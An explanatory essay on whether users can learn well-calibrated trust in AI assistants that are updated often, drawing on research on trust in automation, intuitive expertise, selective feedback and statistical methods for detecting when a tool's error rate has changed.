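# Can users learn well-calibrated trust in AI tools that are frequently updated?

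## What calibrated trust is, and what changes when an AI tool is updated

People who use an AI tool regularly form a view of how far they can trust it, mostly from the answers it has given them. Their trust is well calibrated when that view matches how often the tool is right. Take Ruth, who keeps the books for a small building firm and has put tax and payroll questions to the same AI assistant for eight months. She thinks it is reliable on general rules but unreliable on dates and thresholds, so she checks those and acts on the rest. Then the company that runs the assistant moves her account to a new version without telling her, and the name on the screen stays the same. What she learned about the old version may or may not hold for the new one.

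Something similar happened to ChatGPT users on 11 March 2026, when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-5.1 models from the app. Old conversations continued automatically on newer models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Someone who reopened last week's conversation without reading the notes might not have known that the model had changed.

### Reliability, trust and reliance

A tool's reliability is the share of its outputs that are correct on a stated kind of task. An assistant might be right 97% of the time on general tax rules but only 70% of the time on filing dates, so its overall reliability depends on the mix of questions. Trust is the user's expectation of how likely the tool is to be right. Reliance is what the user does with an output, such as accepting, checking or rejecting it.

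The standard source for the distinction between trust and reliance is Lee and See (2004), *Trust in automation*, which reviewed research on people who work with autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machinery. Earlier writers had used "trust" for a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. Lee and See defined it as an attitude, roughly the user's sense that a machine or person will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. This attitude includes an expected percentage of right answers but is broader than that. They left behaviour out of the definition because trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on is more trouble than the job is worth. Ruth may also doubt an answer and use it anyway because the accountant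 is on holiday and the form is due.

For AI, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people who look for health information with language models, lists much the same influences: confidence in one's own judgement, the task, and the available alternatives. It also warns that lowering people's trust may not make them more selective and may lead them to avoid the tool altogether. If participants in an experiment accept fewer of an AI's answers after seeing it fail, the count alone cannot show whether their trust dropped or they became more confident in their own judgement.

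Lee and See call trust that exceeds a machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. For distrust, they cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, points out that much research still measures trust with a general questionnaire, although calibration is a relation between trust and capability and shifts as the user learns. A trust score alone can't reveal overtrust or distrust, because a score of six out of seven may be too high for one tool and too low for another.

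### Calibration and discrimination

A user's trust is calibrated when, for example, the outputs she trusts at 80% are right about 80% of the time. Calibration describes her trust across a group of outputs. Discrimination is the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones case by case, and a person can have either ability without the other.

Suppose the assistant answers 100 of the building firm's questions and gets 90 right. Ruth's colleague Owen cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, so he gives every answer a 90% chance of being right. He is perfectly calibrated, but he cannot pick out any of the ten errors. Likewise, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a language model that assigns 0.6 confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish its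 right answers from its wrong ones.

Ruth, by contrast, doubts 20 of the answers and gives each a 30% chance of being right. Eight of the ten errors are among them. She gives each of the other 80 answers a 70% chance, and 78 of those are right. Her average trust is 62%, but the tool is right 90% of the time.

A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) applies it to people's judgements of AI answers. To compute it, researchers group the answers by how much confidence the person gave them, then find the absolute difference between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that were right. The error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

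| Group of answers | Number | Average trust | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen: all answers | 100 | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 0 |
| Ruth: answers she doubts | 20 | 30% | 60% | 30 points | 6 |
| Ruth: the other answers | 80 | 70% | 97.5% | 27.5 points | 22 |

Owen's expected calibration error is 0 and Ruth's is 28 points. The measure ignores direction, so someone who overrated the tool by 28 points would get the same score as Ruth. The score therefore needs to be reported with the direction of the error.

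Steyvers and colleagues measure discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly picked right answer received more confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If ties count as half, Owen scores 0.5 and Ruth about 0.83.

Real users are more like Owen. In the part of the study where 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right, their average AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal confidence, which participants could not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same task. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old. Newer work suggests that even the internal signal has limits. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results and found that it mostly scores between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic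 factual questions. They also simulated a model with a 25% error rate and an AUC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model also had to withhold 52% of its right answers. A user who discriminates no better than that, and who discards the answers she doubts, would also lose about half of the right answers to reach the same error rate.

Which ability matters more depends on the decision. If Ruth and Owen each have time to check 20 answers, Ruth catches eight errors, while Owen, choosing at random, catches two on average. But a user needs calibration to judge whether checking is worth the time at all. With one answer in ten wrong, and assuming a check always exposes an error, Owen should check everything if a mistake would lose him more than ten times as much time as a check takes. Ruth believes that 30% of her 80 better answers are wrong, so she would start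 checking them once a mistake would lose her a little over three times as much time as a check takes. Their true error rate is 2.5%, so checking them saves time only when that ratio is above forty. Anywhere between those two ratios, she would waste time checking them.

An update can disrupt either ability without affecting the other. If the new version makes half as many errors, all of the old kind, Ruth still doubts the right answers, but her percentages are even further off than before. If it makes the same number of errors on different questions, Owen's flat 90% is still perfectly calibrated, but Ruth checks the wrong 20 answers. Lee and See use "temporal specificity" to mean how closely a person's trust follows changes in what a machine can do over time, and "functional specificity" to mean trust that differs between a machine's functions. Ruth has some functional specificity because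 she judges the assistant separately on general rules and on dates. The assistant hasn't changed in the eight months she has used it, so nothing has tested whether her trust would follow a change.

### What an update can change

"A new version" suggests a new model, but a good deal else stands between a user's question and the answer. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort the possible changes into layers. At the model layer, the provider alters the weights, the numbers inside the model that training produces, for instance by training it further or by storing the numbers at lower precision to save money. The system layer is the machinery around the model. It includes:

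- the system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider places ahead of the user's message;
- safety classifiers, which are filters that screen requests and answers;
- retrieval, the step that looks up documents for the model to draw on, and the tools the model can use;
- routing, which decides which of several models handles a request;
- the inference budget, which limits how much computing, and so how much reasoning, goes into an answer.

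The surface layer is where the user interacts with the system. A chatbot app and the programming interface (API) that other software connects to may behave differently even when they use the same model name, and a provider may switch models in the middle of a session.

Changes at the system layer can matter as much to a user as new weights. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added a line to the system prompt of its programming assistant, Claude Code, asking for final responses of at most 100 words unless the task needed more. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) explains that this line, together with other prompt changes, hurt the quality of the code. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company removed the line after four days. Companies can also change how long a model reasons. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the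 thinking time on two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users seemed to prefer faster replies. By mistake it also shortened the Extended setting, which people choose when they want more care, and it took 25 days to restore it, on 4 February. Routing can change which model a user gets. Since March 2026, paying ChatGPT users who reach their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking have been switched to a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, so one person could use both in an afternoon.

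Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not publicly disclose. A change that appears in dated release notes is therefore not silent, though the distinction makes no practical difference to a user who never reads the notes.

### One name, several systems

A model's name is a poor guide to whether the model has changed. Some names are aliases, which the provider can point at new versions, while others are snapshots, which always refer to one fixed version. Google Cloud offers Gemini aliases that automatically move to the latest stable version. OpenAI's API catalogue, *Models*, includes "Chat Latest", which refers to whichever Instant model ChatGPT currently uses. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for ten documented releases in nineteen months, by Abraham and Bucknall's count.

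Users also cannot tell from the form of a model's name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for a dated snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same form, is itself a snapshot. Anthropic keeps a snapshot's weights fixed, but changes to the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the procedure that picks each next word from the model's probabilities) occasionally produce small differences in behaviour.

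Software developers who build on an API can choose a model snapshot, but people who use a chatbot app usually can't. In Abraham and Bucknall's survey, none of the seven providers with both an API and a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using.

Two people using the same named product on the same day can also get different systems. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ordinary chats in October 2026, subscribers on the Plus plan and above got GPT-6 Sol, while people on the Free and Go plans got GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*). Two months earlier, even a single subscriber could use two different models under one name. OpenAI had updated GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chats but not for Work and Codex, its modes for longer tasks and for programming, and both versions kept the name (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). A new slider also let users on the Plus and Pro plans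 choose how much reasoning went into an answer. If Owen tells Ruth that the assistant has become good at filing dates, he may be right about the one he uses, but hers may not have improved.

Whether someone in Ruth's position can have well-calibrated trust depends on three questions. First, can she learn from experience how reliable a tool is? That kind of learning requires regular patterns and prompt feedback on mistakes, and she seldom hears that an answer was wrong. Second, if she does learn it, how much of what she knows still holds after the next update? Third, could she rely on published accuracy figures instead of learning from experience?

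## When experience produces reliable intuition

When Ruth decides that an answer about a filing date needs checking, she acts on an intuition about the assistant. Psychologists argued for decades over whether such intuitions can be trusted. Kahneman and Klein, two well-known opponents in the debate, settled much of it together in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), which explains when experience makes people good judges and when it only makes them confident. They wrote about firefighters, nurses and stockbrokers, but the same conditions apply to someone judging an AI tool.

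### Two traditions that came to agree

Gary Klein belongs to the naturalistic decision making school, which studies how experienced people decide well under pressure. In the 1980s, he and his colleagues found that fire commanders rarely compared options. A commander usually thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work, then used or adjusted it. Other researchers in this school studied nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they knew. The researchers went through particular cases with them and drew out a list of signs, some of which were new to the medical literature.

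Daniel Kahneman's research tradition, heuristics and biases, looked for flaws in expert judgement. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet his sense of knowing each candidate stayed just as strong. He named this the illusion of validity. The tradition's founding text was a 1954 monograph by Paul Meehl, who reviewed about 20 studies and found that simple statistical formulas predicted more accurately than human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, in almost every case.

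Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Their schools had concentrated on different kinds of intuition. The experts Klein studied recognised patterns they had met many times before, while the people in Kahneman's experiments had no such patterns and relied on mental shortcuts. Both men accepted the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is simply recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings stored knowledge to mind.

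### Valid cues and the chance to learn them

If intuition is recognition, people can acquire it only where there is something to recognise. Kahneman and Klein's first condition is therefore an environment with valid cues, meaning observable features that have a stable relationship to what happens next. A burning building probably shows early signs that it is about to collapse, but the public has no such cues for predicting a share price, because buyers would already have acted on any useful information and moved the price. The second condition is an adequate chance to learn the cues, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". People need both conditions to develop real skill, even over a long career.

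A cue can be valid without making the outcome certain. A good poker player loses many hands, but she gets better at spotting favourable bets because the odds stay the same. Similarly, Ruth does not need to be able to predict every mistake her assistant makes. If it gets 30% of filing dates wrong but only 3% of general rules, the type of question is a valid cue to how likely it is to be wrong, even though most of its dates are right.

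Skill also tends to cover only part of a job. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Auditors can be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at detecting signs of fraud. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a financial analyst who can value a company well but cannot predict how its share price will change. People who are skilled at one task find it hard to tell where that skill stops, so they carry their confidence over to the next task.

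In an older review, *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different jobs. He found evidence of expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors, among others. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. The occupations where experts did well tended to offer predictable outcomes, plenty of experience and good feedback, and the things experts judged tended to be stable. A frequently updated AI tool lacks much of that stability.

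A person can't tell whether her intuition is reliable by asking herself how sure she feels. Kahneman and Klein argue that skilled and unskilled hunches feel the same, and that confidence depends largely on how well the available information fits together, whatever its quality. Thin, repetitive evidence can therefore make people very confident. In an interview with McKinsey, Kahneman added that leaders don't need much success to become overconfident. To find out whether Ruth's intuition about her assistant is reliable, we have to look at what she has been judging and how she learned to judge it.

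### How poor judgement can look successful

Even quick, clear feedback can mislead people if they see only some of the outcomes. In 1978 the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people are so confident in judgements that research shows to be poor. They argued that people usually judge in order to act, and that the action determines which outcomes they see. For example, a manager learns how the applicants she hired turned out, but not how the rejected ones would have done.

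Suppose Ruth gets 200 answers from an AI tool over some months, and 90% are right. She discards any answer that opens with a caveat and uses the rest, but the answers with caveats are right just as often as the others. She eventually learns whether each answer she used was right.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right | Does Ruth learn the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers she uses | 144 | 16 | 90% | Yes |
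| Answers she discards | 36 | 4 | 90% | No |

Her rule made her discard 36 correct answers without improving her success rate. Nine in ten of the 160 answers she used were right, but so were nine in ten of the 40 she discarded. The rule seems to work if it is judged only by the answers she used, and so could a rule that was worse than useless. If all 40 discarded answers had been right and the total number of correct answers had been the same, 140 of the 160 she used would have been right, and a success rate of 87.5% would still look like good judgement.

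Ruth's judgement looks better than it is because the base rate, the share of answers that are right to begin with, is high. In a later review restating their argument, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) list two other sources of undeserved success. One is the selection ratio, the share of cases a person accepts. A recruiter with weak judgement who hires only the few most promising applicants will have a higher success rate than an equally weak one who hires half of them. The other is the effect of the person's own action. A waiter who thinks he can spot generous tippers gives them better service, they tip more, and he concludes that he was right. To test his judgement, he would have to serve some of them badly and give some of the supposed misers his best service, which could cost him money. Ruth has a similar problem if she tidies up an answer before using it, because she may credit the assistant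 with a result that she partly produced.

Many careful users check the answers they doubt instead of discarding them, which reverses the bias. In the earlier example, Ruth doubted 20 of 100 answers, and eight of those were wrong. If she checks only these 20, the assistant will seem to be right 60% of the time, when it is actually right 90% of the time. She probably won't learn about the two errors among the 80 answers she trusted unless the tax office contacts her. Users who check only suspicious answers may therefore underrate a tool, while those who never check may overrate it.

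Experiments disagree on how much selective feedback harms judgement. In *Constructivist Coding*, people who learned from selective and biased feedback performed no worse, because they used their general knowledge of the task to fill in the outcomes they had not seen. *Living and Learning*, which used a recruitment task, concluded instead that people's beliefs follow the cases they happen to see, and that people cannot correct for how their own choices selected those cases. The results are compatible if filling in outcomes works only when the general knowledge is right. Ruth would presumably judge the answers she hasn't checked by what she already believes about the assistant, and after an update that belief may be out of date.

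Robin Hogarth later called these two kinds of situation kind and wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate, and it connects outcomes to the judgements that led to them. In a wicked one, feedback is poor, misleading or missing. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells his best-known example, an early twentieth-century physician in New York who was famous for spotting typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues before predicting who would develop the disease, and he was always right because his hands were spreading it.

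### Weather forecasters and psychotherapists

Weather forecasters are the standard example of people who learn good calibration at work. Larrick and Feiler, citing Murphy and Winkler's *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), report that when American forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. In most calibration research, people who say they are 90% sure are right only about 70% of the time. Forecasters make predictions every day from cues such as pressure and wind, and within 24 hours they learn whether it rained, using the same definition of rain each time.

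The quality of expert judgment seems to depend more on the task than on the expert. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) compared forecasts of temperature and precipitation and found much larger differences between tasks than between forecasters. Kahneman and Klein add that forecasters are worse at predicting hail than ordinary rain, another case of fractionated skill.

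Psychotherapists see their patients for months but seldom get such clear feedback. A clinical psychologist may never learn for certain whether a patient had the condition she diagnosed. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* describes a study in which Hannan and colleagues asked clinicians which of their 550 patients would probably get worse. The clinicians named three, but 40 had got worse by the end of therapy. The known rate of deterioration at their practice was already far higher than their predictions implied, so having that statistic available did not stop them from being too optimistic about their own patients.

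Ambulance crews often don't find out whether their assessment was right, because they hand the patient over to a hospital and leave. In a German survey, *The urgent need for patients' diagnoses and outcome feedback*, 47.2% of respondents often or very often wondered what the final diagnosis had been, and 95.4% would use an official way of finding out.

Supplying the missing feedback helps, but only to a limited extent. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, 125 interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays with or without feedback, then ten more without any. Confidence accounted for 5% of the variation in accuracy among interns who had received no feedback, 12% among those who had been told whether they were right, and 19% among those who had also been told why. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*,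 which used harder cases, giving residents the correct diagnosis did not improve their calibration and made them more underconfident about the cases they had got right. Feedback seems to help little when people can't find a cue that separates the cases they get right from the ones they get wrong.

### Judging an AI tool

The type of task is the most promising cue for a person learning when to trust an AI tool. Ruth distinguishes between questions about general rules and questions about filing dates. Answering them requires different things, and she can tell which type she is asking before she reads the answer.

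The assistant's own expressions of doubt are harder to use. A stated confidence of 80%, or a phrase such as "you may want to verify this", is a valid cue only if the model produces it more often when it is wrong. The internal confidence signals that Yona and colleagues reviewed separate right answers from wrong ones only imperfectly, so even a model that faithfully reported its internal confidence would fail to flag many errors for Ruth. A model may also add the same warning to every medical answer, which doesn't help the reader tell which answers are wrong. Experimenters have tested whether people can learn to read such signals when they are told after each answer whether it was right.

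Length and fluency are more likely to mislead. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. Fluency is a poor cue because language models write about as smoothly when they are wrong as when they are right. Yet fluent writing gives the reader a coherent story, which Kahneman considers the source of confidence. Asking the assistant to explain itself again can add to this confidence, since a second explanation from the same model may repeat the first one's mistake and still feel like confirmation.

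Kahneman and Klein thought that people are good at finding simple, strong cues when they have enough experience and rapid feedback, but that they often miss weak cues and apply them inconsistently when they do notice them. If so, Ruth has a fair chance of learning that the tool is less reliable on dates, but a poor chance of learning how much the word "probably" in an answer should lower her trust.

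Some users get much more practice than others. A programmer may run AI-written code dozens of times a day, while someone who asks a chatbot about a rash may do so twice a year. How much practice a person needs depends on the cue. A child learns to tell dogs from cats from a modest number of examples, while chess masters need roughly 10,000 hours. But an answer counts as practice only if the user finds out whether it was right, and whether they find out depends mostly on the task.

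| Task | How soon the user finds out | How clear the feedback is | What she may never learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | Seconds | Clear if the program crashes or fails a test | Faults that no test covers, such as a security hole |
| Looking up a fact | Minutes, if she looks | Clear if there is a good source | Whether the facts she didn't look up were right |
| Tax and payroll questions | Weeks to years | Clear if the tax office objects, but silence proves little | Whether the firm has paid too much |
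| Legal research | Minutes for whether a cited case exists, months or years for whether the argument holds | Clear for the citation, unclear for the argument, since the parties may settle or the court may decide on another ground | Which relevant cases the tool missed |
| Medical advice | Days to years | Often unclear, because many complaints go away by themselves | How she would have fared with different advice |

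Programming gives users feedback most like a weather forecaster's, while medical advice gives them feedback more like a psychotherapist's. But quick feedback often covers only the easier part of a task. A lawyer who looks up every citation can learn within weeks how often the tool invents cases. She learns much less about how often it misreads real ones, and she has no sign of where her tested knowledge of the tool ends. A programmer has the same difficulty with code that runs correctly but is insecure. Both could become skilled at judging part of the tool's work and then trust their judgment on all of it.

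### What an update does to each condition

Hogarth and colleagues distinguish the setting where a person learns from the setting where she uses what she has learned. Learning is kind when the two match, apart from random differences, and wicked when they differ systematically. In one of their examples, a personnel manager uses a test that has always predicted job performance well. Then, without the manager's knowledge, the local university lowers its admission standards and its best graduates stop applying. A user whose assistant has changed without notice is in much the same position, because she learned on the old version and is making decisions about the new one.

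How much this harms her depends on what happens to her cues. Suppose that of every 1,000 questions Ruth asks, 800 are about general rules and 200 are about dates, and that she checks all the answers about dates but no others. The table shows the old version and three possible successors, assuming that checking an answer always exposes any error in it.

| Version | General rules right | Dates right | Total errors | Errors she catches | Errors she misses |
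|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 97% | 70% | 84 | 60 | 24 |
| New, cue still valid | 98% | 80% | 56 | 40 | 16 |
| New, cue weaker | 97% | 95% | 34 | 10 | 24 |
| New, cue reversed | 92% | 97% | 70 | 6 | 64 |

If the cue stays valid, Ruth still catches 71% of the errors. If it weakens, she misses no more errors than before, but 190 of her 200 checks now find nothing. The reversed case could arise if the provider let the assistant look up dates and also cut the time it spends reasoning about everything else. This version makes fewer errors overall than the old one, yet Ruth misses more than twice as many. Her own experience would also mislead her, because she checks only dates. She sees their accuracy rise from 70% to 97% and has good reason to think that the assistant has become more reliable in general.

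An update can also change how answers look without changing how often they are right. When Anthropic told Claude Code to keep its final responses short, a user who had learned to judge responses by their length would have had to relearn how. A provider who tells a model to sound less hesitant could similarly remove a useful signal.

An update makes a user's practice with the old version less informative, and the rarer the errors are, the more answers from the new version the user needs to see. Users may also stop practising on the tasks that have improved. Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid an option that once turned out badly and so never learn that it has got better. If Ruth stopped asking about filing dates after an expensive mistake, she would not discover that a later version gets them right.

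When a tool is updated often, slow feedback can be out of date by the time it arrives. A programmer who sees her code fail within seconds learns about the version she is using now. DeepSeek released ten versions under one name, about two months apart. A lawyer who used a tool updated at that pace and waited a year for a ruling would learn about a version some six releases old.

Hogarth and colleagues note that a changing environment can still be kind if people can learn from experience how it changes, as they do with the seasons. AI updates follow no such schedule, and some make a tool worse by accident, as OpenAI's mistaken cut to the Extended thinking setting did in January 2026. But some patterns depend on the question rather than the model, and these would hold across updates. A question that depends on facts about the building firm that the assistant can't access will be risky with every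 version, and one that combines several unusual rules probably will be too. Ruth can learn to recognise such questions over years of use, and what she learns would still apply after an update.

Ruth's knowledge of bookkeeping also remains useful after an update. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to notice that a case does not fit as a mark of real expertise. Ruth can see that a payroll figure looks too low for a firm of that size, whichever model produced it, because she knows about payrolls. Someone who asks the assistant because she knows nothing about tax is much less protected against its errors.

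Kahneman and Klein still disagree about how far to trust intuition in situations of moderate validity. Klein told McKinsey that most business decisions fall short of high validity but have enough structure to make experienced people's intuitions useful. Kahneman was more cautious, except about situations people have dealt with many times before. His caution seems more appropriate for a recently updated tool, at least for what a user has learned about that tool and not about the work itself.

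Ruth can use a durable cue such as difficulty to judge which questions the assistant is more likely to get wrong, which helps her discrimination. But for her trust to be well calibrated, she also needs to know how often the new version gets hard questions right, and she can't tell from difficulty alone whether that is 70% of the time or 95%. As a tool improves, the gap in accuracy between hard and easy questions may also shrink, which makes the cue harder to learn from the few errors that remain.

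## How many checked answers it takes to track a changing error rate

Ruth can estimate how often the new version is right by checking some of its answers and counting the errors. To see the most she could learn this way, suppose she picks the answers at random, each check shows for certain whether the answer was right, and she makes no arithmetic mistakes. Real users will usually learn less from counting than she would under these conditions.

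### Counting right and wrong answers

Beta-Bernoulli updating is a standard way to combine what someone already believed with what she then counts. A Bernoulli event has two possible outcomes, here a right or a wrong answer, and a Beta distribution describes how plausible she finds each possible reliability between 0 and 100%. Two numbers sum up her starting belief. The prior mean, p, is her first estimate of the reliability, and the prior weight, S, is the number of checked answers she thinks that estimate is worth. After c right answers and f wrong ones, her estimate is:

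(S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Suppose Ruth expects the new version to be right 90% of the time and gives this expectation the same weight as 20 checked answers. She then checks ten answers and finds seven right, so her estimate falls to (18 + 7) / 30, or 83%. Had she given her expectation the weight of 200 answers, her estimate would have fallen only to 89%. Her expectation might come from the old version's accuracy or from a published figure, but the formula doesn't determine how much weight either deserves, so she has to decide.

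*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) uses the same Beta distribution to describe a person's trust in a robot, which shifts after every success or failure. Experiments with older kinds of automation, summarised in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), found that a failure lowers trust much more than a success raises it. An ideal learner would show some of this asymmetry too. If Ruth's estimate is 90% and has a total weight of 20, one more right answer raises it by about half a point, while one wrong answer lowers it by more than four.

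By the rule of three, if Ruth checks n answers and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. After 60 correct answers, that limit is still about 5%. A tool that was wrong 5% of the time would have a 4.6% chance of getting 60 in a row right, and one that was wrong 2% of the time would have a 30% chance. If Ruth gets ten answers a day and checks one in five, she needs 30 days to check 60.

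### Telling two versions apart

Comparing two versions takes far more answers. Suppose the old version was right 95% of the time and the new one is right 90% of the time, so it makes twice as many errors. To tell them apart, Ruth needs about 430 checked answers from each. This figure follows the usual conventions in research, which allow a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none and require an 80% chance of finding a real one. For reliabilities p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of answers per version is:

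n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 comes from the two conventions. Detecting a small difference takes very many answers because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

| Old version right | New version right | Checked answers per version | Days at two checks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | about 30 | 16 |
| 95% | 80% | about 70 | 36 |
| 95% | 90% | about 430 | 216 |
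| 98% | 99% | about 2,300 | over 1,100 |

The last row shows that better tools are harder to track. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the number of errors, but Ruth would need more than three years to confirm the improvement. If she wants separate figures for different kinds of question, such as general rules and dates, she needs the full number of checked answers for each.

Someone who only wants to decide whether to check more often could accept weaker evidence. If Ruth looked only for a drop and tolerated a false alarm one time in ten, about 250 answers per version would be enough to detect a fall from 95% to 90%. That would still take her four months. She could check fewer answers if she asked both versions the same set of questions.

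ChatGPT's models change faster than this. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April 2026, according to ScriptByAI's *Timeline of ChatGPT* (2026), and OpenAI began to roll out GPT-5.6 Sol 77 days later, on 9 July. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary chats on 23 December, according to a notice quoted in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Ruth could check 334 answers in those 167 days, but OpenAI updated the model during that time without changing its name. Levytam's *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol reached ordinary chats in October and that a version of GPT-6.2 Sol was following it by 24 November. A subscriber who moved to each new model as it arrived had GPT-6 Sol for less than eight weeks, enough time to check about 110 answers at Ruth's pace.

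A programmer who runs AI-written code 50 times a day would collect 430 results in nine days. She could compare most of these versions, at least on whether the code runs.

### How fast to forget old answers

The Beta-Bernoulli formula assumes that reliability stays the same, so an answer from last year counts as much as one from this morning. Suppose Ruth has checked 400 answers from the old version and found 95% of them right, but the new version is right only 80% of the time. After she has checked 50 of its answers and found 40 right, her combined estimate is 420 out of 450, or 93%. The 400 older answers made her estimate precise before the update, but now they keep it too high.

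One remedy is a running average that gives older answers less and less weight. After each checked answer, Ruth moves her estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the result, counting a right answer as 100% and a wrong one as 0%. Psychologists call this fraction the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, a wrong answer lowers an estimate of 90% to 85.5%, and a right answer raises it to 90.5%. This gives everything she learned before the weight of 19 answers, however many she has checked.

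With a high learning rate, her estimate follows a change quickly but also swings with every chance error. The table shows how many checked answers it takes for the estimate to move halfway to the new level after a sudden change, and how much the estimate varies when the tool's reliability stays at 90%.

| Learning rate | Checked answers to absorb half of a change | Days at two checks a day | Standard deviation of the estimate |
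|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 7 | 3 | 7 points |
| 0.05 | about 14 | 7 | 5 points |
| 0.02 | about 34 | 17 | 3 points |
| 0.01 | about 69 | 35 | 2 points |

At a learning rate of 0.05, Ruth's estimate reflects half of a sudden change within a week. But it will be more than 5 points off about a third of the time even if nothing has changed, so she could easily mistake random variation for a real 5-point drop. At 0.01, the estimate is much steadier but takes five weeks to reflect half of the change.

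The best learning rate depends on the tool. In *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, the best rate is higher when change is more frequent and lower when results vary more at random. Ruth has to judge both the change and the random variation from the same short list of right and wrong answers.

### Why unannounced changes are harder

If the provider announces an update, Ruth can cut the weight of her old record that day from 400 answers to, say, 20, and then count every new answer in full, rather than forgetting at a constant rate. After 50 answers from the version that is right 80% of the time, her estimate would be (19 + 40) / 70, or 84%, instead of 93%. It would become steadier as she checked more answers.

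A user who isn't told about an update must first work out that it happened. Suppose she already knows that the old version is right 95% of the time, that any new version would be right 80% of the time, and that there is a 1% chance of a switch before each answer she checks. A wrong answer is four times as likely from the new version, so it quadruples the odds that a switch has happened. A right answer multiplies those odds by 0.84, so about eight right answers cancel out one wrong one.

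After a long run of right answers, an ideal learner would put the probability of a switch at about 5%. One error would raise it to 21%, a second in a row to 53%, and a third to 82%. If the new version were right 90% of the time, each error would only double the odds of a switch.

Ruth's real position is worse, because she doesn't know how reliable the new version would be or how often silent updates happen. The tool may also have improved. If she concludes that it has changed, she still has to guess when, to know which of her checked answers came from the old version.

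### How well people detect change

In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) gave people a similar problem with coloured balls. In their first study, 40 participants watched a computer draw ten balls, one at a time, from an urn that held mostly red ones. Before any draw, the computer might switch permanently to an urn that held mostly blue ones. After each ball, participants estimated the probability that the switch had happened. The urns' colour mix ranged from 60:40 to 90:10, and the chance of a switch before each draw ranged from 2% to 20%. Participants knew both numbers in every round, so they had enough information to calculate the correct probability.

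They paid attention mainly to the balls and too little to those two numbers, a pattern that Massey and Wu call system neglect. When the urns were very different and switches were likely, a blue ball should typically have raised their estimate by 23 points but raised it by only 12. When the urns were similar and switches were rare, it should have raised the estimate by 6 points but raised it by only 2. People reacted too weakly in both conditions, but the shortfall was larger where the evidence for a change was strong (11 points, compared with 4).

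In another of the studies, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and, on the whole, overreacted. They changed their predictions 42% more often than an ideal learner would have, and were right 64% of the time instead of 69%. When the urns were similar and switches were rare, they began to predict blue when the probability of a switch having happened was only 11% on average, but when the urns were very different and switches were frequent, they waited until it was 90%.

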